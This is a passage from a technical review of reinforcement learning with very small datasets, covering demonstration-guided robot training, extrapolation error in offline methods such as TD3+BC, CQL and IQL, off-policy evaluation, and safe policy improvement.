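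With AutoSERL, the robot succeeded in all 50 unaided attempts at each of the six tasks after 8 to 45 minutes of training, depending on the task. SERL, the method that AutoSERL extends, had 20 demonstrations and the same training time, but succeeded in only 20 of 50 attempts with the USB plug and 6 of 50 at hanging up a correction tape, and failed every attempt at the other four tasks. A version in which a person watches and corrects the robot also succeeded in all 50 attempts, but needed up to 70 minutes of training and was faster than AutoSERL on only one task.

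The robot learned to complete the plug task in 54 steps instead of 99, so the demonstration did not limit the final policy. It could have done so if the guidance had continued. In a test on the drawer, performance peaked and then fell when the interventions never stopped.

AutoSERL's results are good evidence that about 100 transitions can be valuable, but not that pre-training on them helps. AutoSERL puts the demonstration in a replay buffer and uses it to guide exploration, without first training the policy to copy it. Someone must also mark two recovery points on the path. In the main comparison, the objects and robot always started in the same positions. In a separate test, the plug's starting position varied by up to three centimetres, and AutoSERL still learned more reliably than SERL.

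One demonstration is less useful when the target's position varies. In *ReGIL*, Zhang, Verdoja and colleagues (2026) gave a robot arm one demonstration each of reaching, inserting and opening, then trained it online for less than an hour. With targets in varying positions, a policy that only copied the demonstration succeeded in 40% of 60 trials. Reinforcement learning with a penalty for departing from the demonstration succeeded in 45%, only three more trials.

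Their own method reached 80%. It matches the robot's recent camera images to the most similar part of the demonstration. Early in training, the robot copies the demonstrated action at that point, and successful episodes join the set of examples to copy. The match also provides a reward at every step, so the agent gets feedback before the episode ends.

Much of the gain came from turning one demonstration into many. A policy that copied the enlarged set of demonstrations, with no reinforcement learning, succeeded in 68% of trials, and the difference between it and the full method could be due to chance. With the target in a fixed place, both reached 97%. Zhang and colleagues also used an image network that other researchers had trained on a large collection of pictures, so the system did not rely on the demonstration alone.

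A simulator can similarly turn a few demonstrations into many. *ReinforceGen* (2025) describes an assembly task for which people recorded ten demonstrations on a real robot. The researchers replayed them in simulation, generated more examples automatically and used reinforcement learning to improve a policy there. It succeeded in 70% of 20 trials on the real robot, 2.8 times the rate of a policy trained by copying demonstrations. This saved only real-world interactions, because the agent still practised in the simulator.

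### Small datasets and large pre-trained models

Many recent results combine a few demonstrations with a vision-language-action model, a network that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs robot actions. One such model, OpenVLA, was trained on 970,000 robot demonstrations before users added their own. A gain "from one demonstration" therefore means one demonstration of the new task, in addition to the earlier training data.

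Reinforcement learning can produce large gains after pre-training on very few demonstrations. *A Survey on Efficient Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) reports that RIPT-VLA raised a model's success rate from 4% to 97% with only one demonstration. In *π_RL* (2025), the model needed at least 40 demonstrations to have some success on every task in a set of 40 simulated tasks. Copying a single trajectory per task and then using reinforcement learning brought the model to 98.3% success, slightly more than the 96.9% it reached by copying the full dataset.

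Smaller models gain as well. *Interactive Post-Training for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025), which introduced RIPT-VLA, also applies the method to a network with 20 million parameters, 350 times fewer than OpenVLA. The network first learned by copying five demonstrations of each task. Reinforcement learning then raised its success rate from 50% to 71% on ten long simulated tasks (50 demonstrations in total) and from 64% to 76% on 45 shorter tasks (225 demonstrations). The 71% is slightly above the 69% that the same kind of network achieved by copying 50 demonstrations of each long task.

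These percentages compare a pre-trained policy before and after reinforcement learning, so they measure how much practice improved the policy. To work out how much practice the demonstrations saved, one would also need to know how well the agent does without them.

On one task, *Beyond Imitation* (2026) trained a large pre-trained model with reinforcement learning without first having it copy demonstrations of the task, although the demonstrations still contributed to the training objective. After several million simulated steps, the model had almost no success in simulation and none on the real robot. Copying the demonstrations first was therefore essential for this task, even with a large pre-trained model and the demonstrations in the training objective.

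A low starting success rate is a problem for RIPT-VLA because the agent learns by comparing 16 attempts at a task from the same start. If all 16 fail, there is nothing to compare, and the algorithm discards the group. About 15% of groups contain a success when the success rate is 1%, compared with about 81% when it is 10%. Demonstrations that raise the success rate from 1% to 10% therefore make more than five times as many groups useful, even though the policy is still poor.

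How far demonstrations raise that rate depends heavily on the model. *Achieve What You Imagined* (2026) compares four models trained to copy the same demonstrations of real-robot tasks, with 40 to 200 demonstrations per task. After this training, the models averaged 4%, 9%, 43% and 61%. The researchers then trained the third model further with reinforcement learning, using feedback from a world model, a network that predicts what will happen after an action. This raised its average from 43% to 75%, and its rate on the laptop task from 22% to 68%.

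The type of demonstration can matter as much. *Exploratory Midtraining for Robot Policies* (2026) compares two policies for a two-armed robot that packs groceries, one trained on standard demonstrations and the other on data meant to prepare it for exploration. After the same short online phase, which used only successful episodes, the policy prepared for exploration improved from 60% to 85%, while the standard one stayed at 20%. The standard policy appeared to respond to irrelevant features of the scene. For instance, it packed a bag of chips when asked to pack a toy yak.

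### What the successes have in common

In nearly all of these cases, the logged behaviour was good, or at least mostly sensible. The expert rated many of the 2,118 restaurant dialogues poorly, but most of the individual actions in them were usable. The demonstrations also showed the agents how to reach rewards they would hardly ever have found by chance. Most tasks gave a reward only on completion, so an agent without examples could practise for a long time and learn nothing. Pre-training saves less practice when rewards are easy to find, as in Lin's easier grid world.

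The tasks with the smallest logs were also short or offered few choices. The phone system had 14 action templates and about seven turns. AutoSERL's robots had a continuous range of actions, but they started within 20 centimetres of the goal and could move only a few centimetres to the side. One path covers much of a space that small but little of a large maze, where agents achieved almost nothing even with 10,000 transitions, with or without a guide.

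The published successes may also make small logs look more reliable than they are, because researchers can add data until the starting policy is good enough, while someone with a fixed log of 300 transitions can't. *WoVR* (2026), for example, reports using more demonstrations for harder tasks so that the copied policy would perform well enough before reinforcement learning began.

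## Why can training on a very small dataset give a bad starting point?

Pre-training can give an agent a worse starting point than random weights if its critic overrates actions that the log doesn't contain. The actor learns to choose those actions, and training can't correct the error without new interactions. Small logs make this more likely because they leave more actions untried, and because a network can memorise the logged data without learning anything that generalises.

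### How extrapolation error arises

The temporal-difference update needs a value for the action that the current policy would take in the next state. If the log has no example of that action there, the critic estimates its value from what it has learned about other states and actions, and the estimate may be wrong. Fujimoto and colleagues showed how this extrapolation error can cause an agent that learns only from logged data to fail.

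Suppose that in the pole-balancing task the log contains a left push in state s, which earned a reward of 1 and led to state s′. In s′ the log again contains only a left push, with a true value of 2. A right push there would drop the pole, so its true value is 0, but the critic happens to output 8 for it. The error then spreads:

1. The actor moves towards the action with the highest estimate, so in s′ it switches to pushing right.
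2. The update for the left push in s now uses the value of that right push. With γ = 0.9, the target is 1 + 0.9 × 8 = 8.2, when it should be 1 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.8.
3. For a logged action that earned 1 and led to s, the target becomes 1 + 0.9 × 8.2 = 8.38, when it should be 3.52.
4. No logged transition contradicts the 8, so further training only fits the critic more closely to the wrong targets.

An agent acting for itself would try pushing to the right, drop the pole and lower its estimate of that action's value. Fujimoto and colleagues point out that overestimates can even be useful online, because they lead the agent to try unfamiliar actions.

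The critic's errors don't have to be biased upwards for this to happen, because the actor moves towards whichever actions the critic overrates most. Suppose ten untried actions all have a true value of 2, and the critic's errors are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The highest of the ten estimates will average about 3.5. In a neural network, raising one estimate also tends to raise others, and over very many updates the values can grow without limit.

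Extrapolation error has causes besides untried actions. If outcomes are partly random, a few samples can give a badly wrong average. An action that succeeds half the time looks either perfect or useless if the log contains it only once. The critic also fits the log's most common situations best, and these may be rare once the policy has changed.

A large log doesn't remove the problem. Fujimoto and colleagues trained an agent on a million transitions from an expert at a simulated hopping task. The agent soon moved away from the expert's actions, its value estimates diverged, and it failed to learn. In another test, two agents trained on the same growing buffer for a million steps, but only one chose the actions recorded in it. The other did much worse in every run.

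With a small log, the critic has to extrapolate far more than with a large one. When states are continuous, 300 transitions will hardly ever include the same state twice. The log then contains only one action for each state, and the critic extrapolates the values of all the other actions.

### Three standard remedies

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents TD3+BC, conservative Q-learning and implicit Q-learning among the major algorithms for dealing with actions outside the log.

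TD3+BC keeps the actor close to the logged actions. Fujimoto and Gu (2021), in *A Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning*, took TD3, a widely used actor-critic algorithm, and added a copying term to the actor's objective. The actor now maximises the average over the log of

λ Q(s, π(s)) − (π(s) − a)²

where a is the logged action. The weight λ is 2.5 divided by the average absolute value of Q, so the balance between the two terms doesn't depend on the scale of the rewards. If the values average 100, λ is 0.025. For an action that ranges from −1 to 1, moving 0.5 away from the logged choice then costs 0.25, which pays off only if the critic's estimate rises by more than 10.

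This limits the harm an overrated action can do, but only in logged states. In a state unlike any in the log, the policy has no similar example to copy. Fujimoto and Gu found that even policies trained on the usual large benchmark logs could be unstable. The final policy did well in some episodes and badly in others, and its score depended on exactly when training stopped. Policies trained online with TD3 varied much less.

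Conservative Q-learning changes the critic. Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, add a penalty to the critic's usual squared error, so that it minimises the average over the log of

w · [log Σₐ′ exp Q(s, a′) − Q(s, a)] + ½ · (Q(s, a) − target)²

where a is again the logged action, the sum runs over all actions a′, and w sets the strength of the penalty. The logarithm of the sum is close to the highest value in the state, so the penalty is large when some action has a much higher value than the logged one. In the example, with 8 for the right push and 2 for the logged left push, the square bracket comes to about 6 (leaving out the option of not pushing). If training lowers the right push to 0, the bracket falls to about 0.13.

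Kumar and colleagues proved that if w is large enough, the critic will, with high probability, not overestimate the policy's value in any logged state. Other things being equal, the weight needed is proportional to 1/√n, where n is the number of times the state appears in the log. A state that appears once therefore needs a weight ten times as large as one that appears 100 times. But a heavy penalty also lowers the values of good actions that are missing from the log. The tutorial *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) warns that the method tends to make values too low. The proof also assumes that the log contains every possible action in each of its states, which is impossible when actions are continuous.

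Implicit Q-learning never needs the value of an unlogged action. Kostrikov, Nair and Levine (2021), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning*, train an additional network, V(s), to estimate the value of a state, and use r + γV(s′) as the critic's target. They want V to reflect the better logged actions, so they train it to minimise the average of

|τ − 1(u < 0)| · u², with u = Q(s, a) − V(s)

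where 1(u < 0) equals 1 if u is negative and 0 otherwise. With τ = 0.9, errors count nine times as much when V is too low as when it is too high. If the log contains two actions in a state, with values of 1 and 5, ordinary regression would set V to 3, but this loss sets it to 4.6. The actor then learns by copying the logged actions, each with a weight of exp(β(Q(s, a) − V(s))), so it copies the better ones more strongly.

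When the log contains only one action per state, V equals the value of that action whatever τ is, so every weight is exp(0) = 1 and the method becomes behavioural cloning. It can do better only if the networks generalise across neighbouring states, so that actions from one state are compared with actions from another.

In *Look Beneath the Surface*, Cheng, Zhan and colleagues (2023) tested all of these methods on small logs from D4RL, a public benchmark collection for offline reinforcement learning. They cut each log to 10,000 transitions by drawing whole episodes at random. D4RL's "expert" logs come from a fully trained agent, and its "medium" logs come from one about a third as good. "Medium-replay" logs contain everything the medium agent stored while it was learning, and "medium-expert" logs are half medium and half expert. The table averages the methods' scores over 12 locomotion logs,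 with 0 for random behaviour and 100 for an expert.

| Method | Full logs (200,000 to 2 million transitions) | 10,000 transitions |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | 66 | 17 |
| TD3+BC | 81 | 15 |
| Conservative Q-learning | 83 | 23 |
| Implicit Q-learning | 83 | 22 |

On the full logs, the offline methods beat plain copying by about 15 points or more. With 10,000 transitions, conservative and implicit Q-learning beat it by only about 6 points, and TD3+BC was no better than copying.

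The result was similar on four robot-hand tasks with about 5,000 transitions from human demonstrations. TD3+BC scored a total of 11 points out of roughly 400, compared with 36 for copying and 77 for implicit Q-learning.

### Memorising the log

Copying the logged actions also does badly on small logs, although it involves no critic and so no extrapolation error. In *Sparse-Reg*, Arnob, Fujimoto and Precup (2025) trained networks to copy logged actions and tested them on 200,000 further transitions from the same source. Over a million updates, the error kept falling on the training transitions but rose on the held-out ones, most clearly for logs of 5,000 and 10,000 transitions. The networks were memorising the logged actions and getting worse at predicting what the same behaviour policy would do in other states.

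A critic can also memorise the data. Macaluso, Sestini and Bagdanov describe a critic with narrow peaks of value at the logged states and unreliable values between them. More training can then make the policy worse. When Cheng and colleagues trained TD3+BC on 10,000 medium transitions from the halfcheetah, a two-legged running robot, the policy's score dropped sharply as training went on.

### When pre-training made online learning fail

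In *Small Dataset, Big Gains*, Macaluso, Sestini and Bagdanov (2023) tested whether an agent pre-trained on so little data can recover once it starts learning online. They used four simulated robots that learn to move forward: an ant, a hopper, a walker and a halfcheetah. For each robot, they drew 10,000 transitions from each of three D4RL logs (random, medium-replay and medium-expert). Each sample was between 0.5% of the largest log and 5% of the smallest.

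They pre-trained an agent on each sample with TD3+BC for 200,000 iterations, then dropped the copying term and continued online with TD3 for another 500,000. With mini-batches of 256, pre-training would use each transition about 5,000 times. For comparison, they ran TD3 online from random weights without a log.

At best, plain pre-training did about as well as training from scratch. The pre-trained agent failed to learn online at all with the ant, with the walker on random and medium-replay data, and with the hopper on random and medium-expert data. Half of the hopper's medium-expert log came from an expert, so good demonstrations didn't guarantee a usable start. In nearly all settings, performance also dropped when the agent switched to online learning.

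Macaluso and colleagues filled the online replay buffer with new transitions from the pre-trained actor, so the log could affect online training only through the pre-trained networks. These failures therefore don't show that the logs themselves were harmful.

To see what had gone wrong, they used one expert episode to test critics trained on the ant's medium-replay log. The critic trained on 10,000 transitions gave values far outside the scale of the task's rewards. Training on 50,000 removed most of this error, bringing the values much closer to those of a critic trained online for a million iterations. This is only one episode of one task, so it doesn't establish 50,000 as a general threshold.

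Macaluso and colleagues then tried to make better use of the original 10,000 transitions by training a world model on them to predict the next state. During pre-training, they replaced the recorded next state with the model's prediction in half of each mini-batch. The predictions include some randomness, so the critic trains on a slightly different next state each time and overfits the 10,000 transitions less. They predicted only one step ahead, because the errors of a model trained on so few data would add up over longer sequences.

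With this augmentation, the ant, hopper and walker reached a score of 100 after only 100,000 online iterations when the log was medium-replay or medium-expert. With random data, the ant and walker improved only slightly. The halfcheetah gained almost nothing from any log, and with random data the augmentation made it worse. The method therefore needs some competent behaviour in the log, but that doesn't guarantee an improvement.

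They also separated the effects of the two networks by starting online learning with only one of them pre-trained. These tests again used 10,000 transitions from the ant's medium-replay log.

| Networks pre-trained | Without augmentation | With augmentation |
|---|---|---|
| Actor only | Online learning failed | Better than from scratch, with no initial drop |
| Critic only | Slightly better than from scratch | Much better than from scratch, after a large initial drop |
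| Actor and critic | Online learning failed | Better than with the actor only, with a small initial drop |

Without augmentation, a random actor was a better starting point than a pre-trained one, even though the critic's values were the ones that were so far off. The pre-trained actor had spent 200,000 iterations adapting to those values, and the actor also collects the new data. A likely explanation is that a badly trained actor keeps producing transitions that neither network can learn much from, though Macaluso and colleagues didn't test this directly.

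### Other methods for scarce data

A simple way to stop a network from memorising its training data is to give it fewer weights. Sparse-Reg, the method of Arnob and colleagues, scores each weight by how strongly removing it would affect the training loss. It keeps the top 5% of weights for logs of 5,000 or 10,000 transitions and the top 25% for logs of 50,000 or 100,000, and sets the rest to zero. It repeats this selection every 5,000 updates during the first 200,000 updates.

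With 10,000 expert transitions from the walker, implicit Q-learning earned an average reward of 224 per episode with the full network and 4,928 with 5% of its weights. With 5,000 transitions, the rewards were 323 and 3,988. Using a smaller network instead didn't consistently raise the reward.

The share of weights matters a great deal, though. With 5,000 expert transitions from the halfcheetah, the average reward was 109 with 1% of the weights, 2,454 with 5% and −323 with 25%. Arnob and colleagues could find the best setting by running the policies in the simulator, which someone with only a log can't do.

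Cheng and colleagues' method, TSRL, uses a regularity in physics. It trains one model to predict how an action changes the state and another to predict the reverse change from the next state. The two predictions should cancel out, and TSRL treats the action as unreliable if they don't. TD3+BC penalises any departure from the logged actions, but TSRL allows an unlogged action if the two predictions for it cancel out and it resembles logged actions in the models' internal representation.

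TSRL averaged 49 points over the same 12 logs of 10,000 transitions, more than twice the average of conservative or implicit Q-learning. But learning a model of the environment isn't enough by itself. MOPO, an older method that trains its policy on transitions simulated by a learned model, averaged under 4 points.

A third approach first trains the critic on an easier problem. Park, Park and Lee (2025), in *Pretraining a Shared Q-Network for Data-Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning*, train most of the critic's layers to predict the next state, then replace the final layer and continue with an ordinary offline method. The next state is recorded in the data, whereas the critic's usual target depends on its own estimates, so the early layers can learn from a reliable target before extrapolation error affects training.

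Park and colleagues tested this with TD3+BC on samples of 1% to 100% of D4RL logs, where 1% of a million-transition log is 10,000 transitions. On random data from the halfcheetah and walker, their method did better with 1% of the log than plain TD3+BC did with all of it. On medium data, it needed 3% of the log to match or beat plain TD3+BC trained on the full log, and on the other types it needed 10%.

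These comparisons make the method look somewhat better than it is, because Park and colleagues report the best score during training, not the final one. Here too, picking the best point to stop requires running the policy in the environment. They also drew individual transitions at random from across the whole log, so a sample of 10,000 came from many more episodes than a real log of that size would contain.

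The results on the human demonstrations for the robot hand are less encouraging. These logs contain only 25 demonstrations per task. The next-state training changed implicit Q-learning's score by less than 4 points on each of the four tasks, and TD3+BC's by less than 1. With a third method, AWAC, the score for hammering a nail rose from 8 to 37, but the score for opening a door fell from 61 to 30. Scores varied so much between runs that neither change is strong evidence that the training helped or hurt.

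Next-state training can also make online learning worse. In a separate experiment, Park and colleagues let an agent act at random, trained the critic's early layers on the resulting data and then started online learning. With soft actor-critic, another standard algorithm, this cut the average reward from 3,357 to 1,420 on the hopper and from 5,546 to 479 on a simulated humanoid. TD3 did slightly better with this preparation on most of the tasks. Park and colleagues suggest that random actions keep the agent close to its starting states, so the critic learns little about the rest of the task.

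### Too few, too poor or too narrow?

A log can be small, poor or narrow, and the methods above don't help equally with each problem. A million transitions of random steering make a large log of poor data. If a good driver records a few hundred transitions on an empty road, the data are good, but the log is small. It is also narrow, because it has no examples of avoiding another car or recovering from a skid.

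The clearest evidence on dataset size comes from Arnob and colleagues, who drew logs of different sizes from the same source. With medium data from the walker, implicit Q-learning earned average rewards of 281 from 5,000 transitions, 228 from 10,000, 2,216 from 50,000 and 2,303 from 100,000. Nearly all the improvement came between 10,000 and 50,000 transitions. The ant's critic became reasonable in the same range in Macaluso and colleagues' experiment.

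Better behaviour in the log doesn't make up for a lack of data. With 5,000 transitions, TD3+BC did better with medium data than with expert data on all three robots that Arnob and colleagues tested:

| Robot | 5,000 medium transitions | 5,000 expert transitions |
|---|---|---|
| Halfcheetah | 517 | −261 |
| Hopper | 1,388 | 426 |
| Walker | 764 | 133 |

This is probably because an expert repeats much the same movements and rarely gets into trouble, so the log doesn't show how to recover. Once the copied policy makes a small mistake, it is in unfamiliar states. This explanation would also fit Cheng and colleagues' results on the halfcheetah. With 10,000 expert transitions, none of the standard methods scored above 5, and the researchers suspect that the data were too narrow. On this evidence, a short log of flawless behaviour may be a worse basis for offline training than an equally short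 log with some mistakes and recoveries.

Most of the other experiments change more than one thing. Cheng and colleagues drew whole episodes, so their small logs are also narrow. An expert's 10,000 transitions, for example, may come from only ten runs of 1,000 steps. To test narrowness separately, they removed all the fast movement from the walker's full medium and medium-expert logs. All the standard methods did poorly, conservative Q-learning especially, but TSRL learned to walk faster than anything in the log. This test doesn't isolate narrowness either, because the filtered logs were smaller and had lost some of the best behaviour.

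The effect of data quality is just as hard to isolate. *Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reports that conservative Q-learning gets worse as the share of random transitions in a mixture of random and expert data rises, but raising that share also lowers the share of expert data. *Re:Frame* (2025) addresses the related problem of learning from a few expert examples among many poor ones. Its agents learn to look up examples in an expert memory about 0.1% the size of the dataset. That helps someone with a large, mediocre log and a few good episodes, but not someone with only the good episodes.

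None of these experiments used a log of only a few hundred transitions. On tasks like these, such a log would probably be too small and too narrow, and offline reinforcement learning would do no better than copying and might do worse. A small log can be enough on simpler tasks. Riedmiller's pole-balancing network learned from about 1,200 transitions. Because these came from random pushes, they included all three actions across the narrow range of angles and speeds that the pole passes through before it falls, so the network had little to extrapolate.

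## Can one tell from the log whether the pre-trained policy is any good?

With a log of a few hundred interactions, one can usually score a policy reliably only if it behaves much like the policy that produced the log. Arnob et al. and Park et al. found their best settings and stopping points by running policies in a simulator. Someone who has only the log must instead use off-policy evaluation, which means estimating a new policy's performance from a record of another policy's choices.

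### Reweighting logged episodes

Importance sampling gives more weight to the episodes that the new policy would have been more likely to produce. Write b(a|s) for the probability that the behaviour policy takes action a in state s, and π(a|s) for the same probability under the new policy. The weight of an episode with H steps is

w = [π(a₁|s₁) / b(a₁|s₁)] × … × [π(a_H|s_H) / b(a_H|s_H)].

If the n logged episodes have weights w₁ to w_n and returns G₁ to G_n, the estimated return of the new policy is

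(w₁G₁ + … + w_nG_n) / n.

Suppose the new policy is deterministic (it always takes the same action in a given state), and the behaviour policy picks that action 80% of the time at each of 20 steps. A single mismatch makes an episode's weight zero. Only 0.8²⁰, or about 1.2%, of episodes match throughout, so a log of 300 episodes leaves three or four. Each of these has a weight of about 87. If they all earned a return of 10, the estimate is 8.7 with three matches and 11.6 with four. There is also a 3% chance that no episode matches, which makes the estimate 0.

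Weighted importance sampling divides by the sum of the weights instead of n. It gives 10 with either three or four matches, but the estimate still depends on only those few episodes. The effective sample size makes this visible:

n_e = (w₁ + … + w_n)² / (w₁² + … + w_n²).

If four episodes have equal weights and the rest have zero, the effective sample size n_e is 4. If the nonzero weights are 8, 1 and 1, it is only about 1.5, because one episode dominates. *Lessons from Contextual Bandit Learning in a Customer Support Bot* (2019) recommends n_e as a diagnostic, since when it is small, one can't tell from the data how good the policy is. It depends only on the weights, so one can calculate it before looking at any rewards.

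Many more episodes match when agreement is closer. At 95% agreement per step, about 108 of the 300 episodes match throughout. But at 80% agreement over 50 steps, about 70,000 episodes would be needed to expect one match. In *Using Options and Covariance Testing for Long Horizon Off-Policy Policy Evaluation*, Guo, Thomas and Brunskill (2017) proved that the number of episodes needed can grow exponentially with their length, with or without the weighted version.

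Importance sampling also requires the behaviour policy's probabilities, which are unknown if a person produced the log. *Removing Temporal Note Redundancy Improves Multimodal Reinforcement Learning for Medicine* (2026) estimates them with a network trained to copy the logged actions, then mixes in 5% random choice so that no probability is zero.

### Fitted Q evaluation

Importance sampling leaves much of the log's information unused. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* points out that it fails over long episodes even when a moderately large log of random actions contains enough information to evaluate any policy.

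Fitted Q evaluation learns from single transitions instead. It works like the fitted Q iteration of Ernst and colleagues, except that each round's target, r + γQ(s′, π(s′)), uses the action the tested policy would take in the next state rather than the action with the highest Q-value. After the last round, the policy's estimated value is the average of Q(s, π(s)) over the logged starting states. In the example, all 6,000 transitions contribute, including those from episodes that don't match. Doubly robust methods combine this Q-function with importance sampling to make the estimate less noisy.

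The drawback is extrapolation error, as in pre-training. The actor may have chosen an action missing from the log because the critic overestimated its value, and a second critic trained on the same small dataset may well overestimate it too.

In *When is Offline Policy Selection Sample Efficient for Reinforcement Learning?* (2023), Liu, Nagarajan and colleagues used conservative Q-learning to train 90 policies on logs from Atari video games, varying the number of training steps and the strength of the penalty. The estimates from fitted Q evaluation were a poor guide to which policies were better, even though the logs came from a benchmark built for offline learning.

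Liu, Nagarajan and colleagues proved that, in the worst case, picking the best of several policies is no easier than estimating each one's return. Suppose a method could pick the better of two policies from very little data. Add a new first step to the task, at which one action ends the episode with a fixed reward and the other starts the original task. The method's choice then shows whether the policy's return in the original task is above or below the fixed reward. Repeating this with different rewards narrows down the return, so the method could also evaluate policies from little data, which is impossible for some tasks. With A actions and H steps, picking a policy within ε of the best can take on the order of A^(H−1)/ε² episodes. For two actions and 20 steps, A^(H−1) alone is about 524,000. Fitted Q evaluation can need far fewer episodes if the log covers what every candidate policy does,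 but a few hundred transitions seldom will.

### Choosing settings and a stopping point

Offline methods require one to choose settings, such as the penalty in conservative Q-learning, and when to stop training, because a policy can get worse if training goes on too long. In supervised learning, one makes these choices by measuring error on held-out examples. But a held-out transition contains a reward and a next state, not the correct value of the action, so one can't use it to measure a Q-function's error directly.

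The obvious substitute, the squared temporal-difference error, can favour the wrong Q-function when outcomes are partly random, as van der Laan, Syrgkanis and Kallus (2026) explain in *Model Selection for Off-Policy Evaluation via Bellman Tournaments*. This error is the squared gap between Q(s, a) and r + γQ(s′, π(s′)). Suppose a starting state leads with equal probability to X, which gives a reward of 10, or to Y, which gives none, and there is no discounting. The correct values are 5 for the start, 10 for X and 0 for Y. The correct function is off by 5 at the first step, because the next value is either 10 or 0, and by nothing at the second, so its average squared error is (25 + 0)/2 = 12.5. A wrong function with values of 5, 7.5 and 2.5 is off by 2.5 at each step, so its average squared error is only 6.25.

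Their own method does not square the errors, so random errors in opposite directions cancel out. It multiplies each candidate's errors by its differences from the other candidates, averages the products over held-out transitions, and chooses the candidate whose worst average is smallest, after a penalty. With enough data, this picks the correct function in the example. It still needs held-out data, which is hard to set aside when the log is small.

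In *Data-Efficient Pipeline for Offline Reinforcement Learning with Limited Data*, Nie, Flet-Berliac and colleagues (2022) studied this problem with logs as small as 200 episodes. A single split of the log into training and test sets may leave one of them with no high-reward episodes. If a log of 300 episodes contains five successes, a randomly chosen fifth of it will contain none of them about a third of the time.

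They solve this by splitting the log in half at random five times. Each time, they train every combination of algorithm and settings on one half and score the result on the other half with off-policy evaluation. They then retrain the combination with the best average score on the whole log. The table shows the true returns of the policies that different selection methods produced in simulations of a sepsis ward, a maths tutor and a robot task called Transport. Cross-validation divides the log into separate parts and tests on each in turn.

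| Selection method | Sepsis, 200 patients | Tutor, 200 students | Transport, 200 demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-validation, two parts | −10.26 | 1.34 | 0.42 |
| Cross-validation, five parts | −20.32 | 1.19 | 0.42 |
| Two random splits | −13.01 | 1.30 | 0.62 |
| Five random splits | −7.85 | 1.38 | 0.70 |
| Best available candidate | −1.94 | 1.43 | 0.74 |

Five random splits did best in all three, though on another robot task the four methods came within 0.02 of each other. Five-fold cross-validation probably did badly on sepsis because each test set held only 40 patients. Retraining on the whole log leaves no data for a final test, so the procedure picks a policy without showing how good it is. These tests also used 200 whole episodes, and a log of 200 transitions would leave far less data to split.

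*High-Dimensional Off-Policy Evaluation without Sample Splitting using an Onsager Correction* (2026) avoids splitting the data. It corrects the network's prediction on each example to account for having trained on that example, then uses the same data to choose a stopping point and estimate the policy's value. So far this works only for one-step decisions with known logging probabilities. *Sparse Additive Off-Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) handles longer tasks with few episodes by identifying which parts of the state matter, which leaves less to estimate.

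Another approach is to learn a simulator from the log and test hyperparameter settings in it. Coblin, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this with sensor data from a water treatment plant in *Dynamics Models for Offline Hyperparameter Selection in Real-World RL*. Simulators that pieced together recorded transitions from similar situations ranked learning rates roughly correctly. Neural network simulators tended to break down after 50 to 100 steps. The agents only predicted sensor readings and didn't control the plant. Even the smaller log held about 350,000 transitions.

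Choosing the algorithm that did best in published comparisons isn't a safe substitute for this work. *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* (2026) compares algorithms on 114 datasets and reports that careful tuning changes their ranking. There also isn't always a single best point to stop training. In *NFQ2.0* (2025), which returns to pole balancing with 500 logged episodes, a policy from earlier in training was better at swinging the pole up than a later one, but worse at keeping it steady.

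### Keeping the old policy where data are scarce

If the log can't show whether a new policy is better, one can limit how far it departs from the behaviour policy. In *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping*, Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes (2017) do this by counting how often each state-action pair appears in the log. If a pair appears fewer than a set number of times, the new policy takes that action in that state with the same probability as the behaviour policy did. The remaining probability goes to the action with the highest estimated value among those that appear often enough.

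The table applies the rule to one state, with a threshold of 10. The values and probabilities come from an example by Laroche and colleagues, and the counts are invented.

| Action | Times in log | Estimated value | Behaviour policy | Highest estimate only | Safe rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 1 | 10% | 0% | 10% |
| B | 22 | 2 | 40% | 0% | 0% |
| C | 16 | 3 | 30% | 0% | 70% |
| D | 8 | 4 | 20% | 100% | 20% |

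If the estimates are right, the behaviour policy earns 2.6 on average, the safe rule 3.0 and always taking D 4.0, so the safe rule misses 1.0 of a possible gain of 1.4. But D's value is estimated from only eight trials. If its true value is 0, always taking D earns nothing, while the safe rule earns 2.2 and the behaviour policy 1.8. A variant that may take rare actions less often, but never more often, would never take A and would take C 80% of the time. It has no safety guarantee, but it did better in most of the experiments.

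On a 5 × 5 grid with four actions, a discount factor of 0.95 and returns of at most 1, the guarantee requires over eight million observations of every state-action pair to keep the shortfall below 0.1 with 95% confidence. In practice, a threshold of 20 observations was safe on such a grid. Laroche and colleagues repeated the experiment 100,000 times with logs of ten or more episodes. Ordinary batch learning improved on the behaviour policy on average, but its worst 1% of runs were disastrous, sometimes even with large logs. The safe rule avoided nearly all of these failures.

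The safe rule does worst relative to ordinary batch learning when the log is small and the behaviour policy is poor. In randomly generated tasks with a bad behaviour policy, ordinary batch learning beat the safe rule on small logs because almost any change was an improvement. In the extreme case, if 300 transitions are spread evenly over the grid's 100 state-action pairs, each pair has a count of three, so the safe rule with a threshold of 10 wouldn't change the policy at all.

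The deep learning version estimates counts by treating nearby states as similar. On a simulated helicopter task with 10,000 to 30,000 transitions, ordinary deep Q-learning produced policies that were worse on average than the behaviour policy, while the safe version produced better ones. Two extensions would help with small human logs. *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping* (Nadjahi, Laroche and Tachet des Combes, 2019) replaces the cut-off with a limit on policy change that tightens as uncertainty grows, so the policy can still change a little where data are scarce. *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy* (Simão, Laroche and Tachet des Combes, 2019) estimates the behaviour policy from the log when it is unknown, and loses little performance by doing so.

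### Testing the policy online

Once the agent is allowed to act, one can test the policy by running it, but telling two policies apart can take more episodes than the log contains. According to the survey *Physical AI* (2026), distinguishing success rates of 60% and 70% takes about 356 episodes per policy, at the 5% significance level and with an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The same calculation gives about 82 episodes each for 60% and 80%, and about 20 each for 50% and 90%. A short test can therefore identify a very bad policy but not rank two decent ones. Even after 20 successes in 20 attempts, the true success rate could plausibly be as low as 83%.

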